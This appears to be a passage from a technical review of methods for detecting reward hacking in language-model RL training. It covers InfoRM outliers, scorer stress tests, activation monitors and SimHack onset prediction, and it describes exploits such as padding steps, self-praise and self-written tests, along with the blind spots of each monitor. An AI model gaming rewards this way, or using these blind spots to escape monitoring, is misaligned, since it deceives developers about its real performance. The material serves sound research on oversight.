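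GPT-4 also supplied the hacking labels, using instructions that listed common symptoms, including excessive caution, off-target answers, and wordy or repetitive text. The results therefore show that the outlier share tracks faults GPT-4 can recognise, but not that it would also track hacking GPT-4 misses. Counting words and refusals might find some of the same faults with less computation.

The method depends on InfoRM. In the vectors of a standard reward model, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably indicate hacking. If InfoRM is the run's reward model, its vectors are available with almost no extra computation. Otherwise, InfoRM must be trained separately, and each monitored response needs another pass through a model with several billion parameters. Using InfoRM for the reward doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. The version based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.5% on RewardBench, a test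 of reward models, against 77.3% for the standard version, and the two were nearly equal on comparisons like those in their training data.

Miao and colleagues also tried the distance as a penalty during RL. The penalised policies had a low outlier share, as expected, because the penalty acts on the distance that the metric measures. GPT-4's comparisons of the policies' answers are more informative. On harmlessness prompts with Llama 2, the penalised policy won 39.2% of comparisons against the policy without the penalty, lost 16.3% and tied the rest.

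InfoRM's main strength, discarding information that doesn't help predict annotators' preferences, also limits what it can detect. If annotators never noticed security flaws in code, for example, training may have removed information about those flaws from the vectors. A hack that was already common in the starting model's outputs would also go unnoticed, because its vectors would lie well inside the normal range.

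### Stress tests for the scorer

A stress test of a scorer changes a response in a known way and scores it again. The score should stay the same if the change doesn't affect quality, and fall if the change introduces an error. A scorer that fails this test has a weakness that a policy could exploit, even if no policy has done so yet.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested five process reward models, which score each step of a solution as well as or instead of its final answer. They used 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems and gave about half of them a plausible error in the middle. They then altered the solutions in three ways that should not affect correctness:

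- **Padding** adds steps that restate or recheck earlier ones.
- **Reordering** moves steps without placing any step before one it depends on.
- **Confidence markers** are phrases such as "clearly" that add no content.

Padding raised the score by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions with the Qwen2.5 model. Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen when the total score is the mean of the step scores. If a solution has n steps with a mean score of r, and someone adds m steps with a mean score of r′, the total changes by

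m · (r′ − r) / (n + m)

Suppose a solution's four steps average 0.6, and four added restatements average 0.8 because it's easy to restate something correctly. The overall average rises from 0.6 to 0.7. In a GRPO group, the padded solution would have a higher advantage than the same solution without padding, so the policy could learn to pad.

Reordering had the strongest effect on a model called Math-Shepherd. The correlation between its scores and correctness fell from an already modest 0.381 to 0.229. Random noise alone would need about 1.8 times the variance of the original scores to cause this drop. The paper measures correlation separately from score increases because either can change without the other. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged, while random changes weaken it even if the average score stays the same.

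Altering a solution can make it invalid. Three annotators checked 500 altered solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones were no longer valid, compared with 3.6% of the padded ones and 1.1% of those with confidence markers. The main analysis excluded the invalid cases found. A good scorer should give an invalid solution a lower score, so people need to check a sample of the altered solutions before they conclude that a drop in score is the scorer's error.

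*EST-PRM* tests scorers and doesn't show that policies learn these tricks during training. Developers could apply the same idea to a run by altering and rescoring rollouts from successive checkpoints. Suppose a program removes self-praise from the responses, and the mean proxy reward falls by 0.1 points at step 100 but by 0.6 at step 400. By step 400, the policy is earning much more of its reward from self-praise. Scoring three altered versions of each of 512 responses every 20 steps adds about 15% to the scorer's work, and a language model may have to write the alterations. The test finds only weaknesses that someone thought to look for.

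The best-known accuracy figures connected with this approach are weak evidence for it. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) report that 78.4% of their detectors' alarms were correct (precision) and that the detectors caught 81.7% of hacking episodes (recall). The six detectors in the 2025 version look for signs such as sudden jumps in reward or unusual sequences of actions, and some compare the proxy with the true reward, which RLHF developers don't have. None of them alters any outputs, although the paper's later title mentions "Evaluator Stress Tests". The figures come from 2,156 expert-labelled episodes of agents in games, simulated robotics and similar environments, so they don't show how well stress tests would work on language models.

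### The policy's own activations

Activations are the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. A monitor that reads them could detect signs of reward hacking that are hard to see in the response. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built one for versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B.

One monitor is trained to distinguish the activations of two versions of each model. One version was trained on ordinary instruction data, and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the stated method of evaluation. The monitor takes the activations from the last four layers at each token. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes activations as a combination of a few active features, converts them into 8,000 features. After some compression, a linear classifier for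 each layer estimates the probability that the activations come from the hacking version. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the monitor on versions trained with a mixture of ordinary and hacking data, which the monitor had not seen. The average probability of hacking generally rose with the share of hacking data, though it levelled off for Qwen. They also compared the monitor's decisions on individual responses with GPT-4o's. The table shows F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

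| Share of hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

Agreement is fairly high, but more hacking data doesn't always make detection easier. Several values repeat exactly, which might be due to a small test set or a copying error.

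A larger doubt is that the classifier could have learned other differences between the two datasets, such as style, because its training labels marked every token from the hacking version as hacking and every token from the ordinary version as harmless. Its agreement with GPT-4o suggests that it learned something relevant to hacking. But GPT-4o judges only the text, so the comparison can't confirm that the monitor detects hacks that are invisible in the response.

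All the hacking data came from a single benchmark, which the paper lists as a limitation. The monitored models had also finished training. In an RL run, the policy's activations change with its parameters, so a classifier that worked at the start may gradually become less reliable. Rechecking it against fresh labels during the run would detect this. Readings also depend on the prompt format. Asking for written reasoning raised the hacking probability for some lightly contaminated Llama and Falcon models, so evaluations at different checkpoints need to use the same format.

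The extra computation should be modest. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,096 activations per layer, converting four layers into features takes less than 2% as much arithmetic as a pass through the model. Storing the activations is less practical, because those for a batch of 512 responses with 500 tokens each would take up about 8 GB. Preparing the monitor probably takes more effort than running it, since preparation requires examples of hacking, two trained versions of the model and the autoencoders.

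### Predicting the onset of hacking before a run

A policy may learn to hide its hacks from a detector that is used as a training signal. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, instead use labels of hacking to predict how soon hacking will take over in a planned RLVR run. They define *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts show hacking. If a run never reaches this level, they record its last step.

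SimHack simulates training without modeling the network's parameters. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, hacks the reward or does neither. At each step, it samples rollouts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using effects learned from earlier runs. A successful hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible times when hacking begins.

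Deng and colleagues trained models on programming problems with a loophole that let the policy write its own test function. They fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted onset for eight training recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model and compared the predictions with real runs. The recipes varied in prompt order, learning rate and number of rollouts per prompt.

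| Prediction from | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Both methods had zero error on one recipe, perhaps because its runs never reached onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%. A simulator can do better than five real runs because onset varies with the random seed, which makes the median of five runs a noisy estimate.

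The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while one run of the larger model took about 49, so reference runs save compute once there are three or more recipes to compare. This calculation leaves out the compute needed to estimate the starting probabilities. The researchers sampled 1,024 rollouts for each of 992 prompts, about a million in total, or roughly 20 times as many as a typical run of the larger model generates at the default settings. They need to do this only once per starting model, and a smaller sample might be enough, but the initial sampling takes considerable compute.

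In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with four new prompt orders chosen using SimHack than with four standard orders. An order that started with easy problems led to relatively early hacking, possibly because correct solutions became rare later and competed less with the hack. More rollouts per prompt could also make hacking start earlier, since they give the policy more chances to discover a rare hack.

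SimHack can also rank prompts by how much rewarding a hack on one prompt spreads hacking to other prompts. In one setting, the three highest-ranked prompts had rollouts with hard-coded answers or other shortcuts, which were initially much rarer than ordinary mistakes. This supports examining prompts individually, although the ranking doesn't use KL.

These predictions cover only hacks that a labeller already recognises. A policy that hacks in 10% of its rollouts hasn't reached onset under the paper's definition, so checkpoints before the predicted onset may still hack.

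### Rare, subtle and widespread faults

The studies used different models and faults, so the following comparison of the four monitoring checks is a judgement based on how they work.

| Check | Rare fault | Subtle fault | Widespread fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL by prompt group and token | Good if the reference almost never showed it | Weak if it resembles a harmless change | Good unless it was already common |
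| InfoRM outliers | Possible, if people read the outliers | Weak if annotators overlooked it | Good if responses differ from the starting model's |
| Stress tests | Can find the weakness before the policy uses it | Good if someone knows what to alter | Good for known features |
| Activations | Many false alarms likely | Possible, if it resembles the training examples | Good for familiar hacks |

If a fault is rare, a batch of 512 responses might contain only about five hacks, or 1%. Even if InfoRM places every hack among the outliers, the share of outliers rises only from 1% to about 2%, which could be chance. Reading the outliers would probably still reveal the problem, because there would be only about ten and half would be hacks. An activation monitor that caught 80% of hacks and flagged 5% of harmless responses would produce about four correct alarms and 25 false ones. Reading only the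 responses with the highest hacking probabilities would take less time, though it might miss some hacks.

Suppose a medical answer has a subtle fault, such as a dangerous dose in otherwise normal text. KL may show only that a number changed. InfoRM can help only if its training comparisons taught it to distinguish safe doses from dangerous ones. If someone knows the correct dose, a stress test can substitute it and check whether the score rises. An activation monitor may find nothing, because a policy can give a wrong dose without the internal patterns associated with gaming an evaluation.

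Widespread faults are easier to find than rare ones, unless they were already common before RL. KL and InfoRM both measure departures from the starting model, so both can miss faults it already had, and using them together gives less protection than it seems to. Stress tests and activation monitors don't depend on the starting model behaving well. Adding a stress test to the KL check would therefore cover more kinds of failure than adding InfoRM, at least for weaknesses that developers can anticipate.
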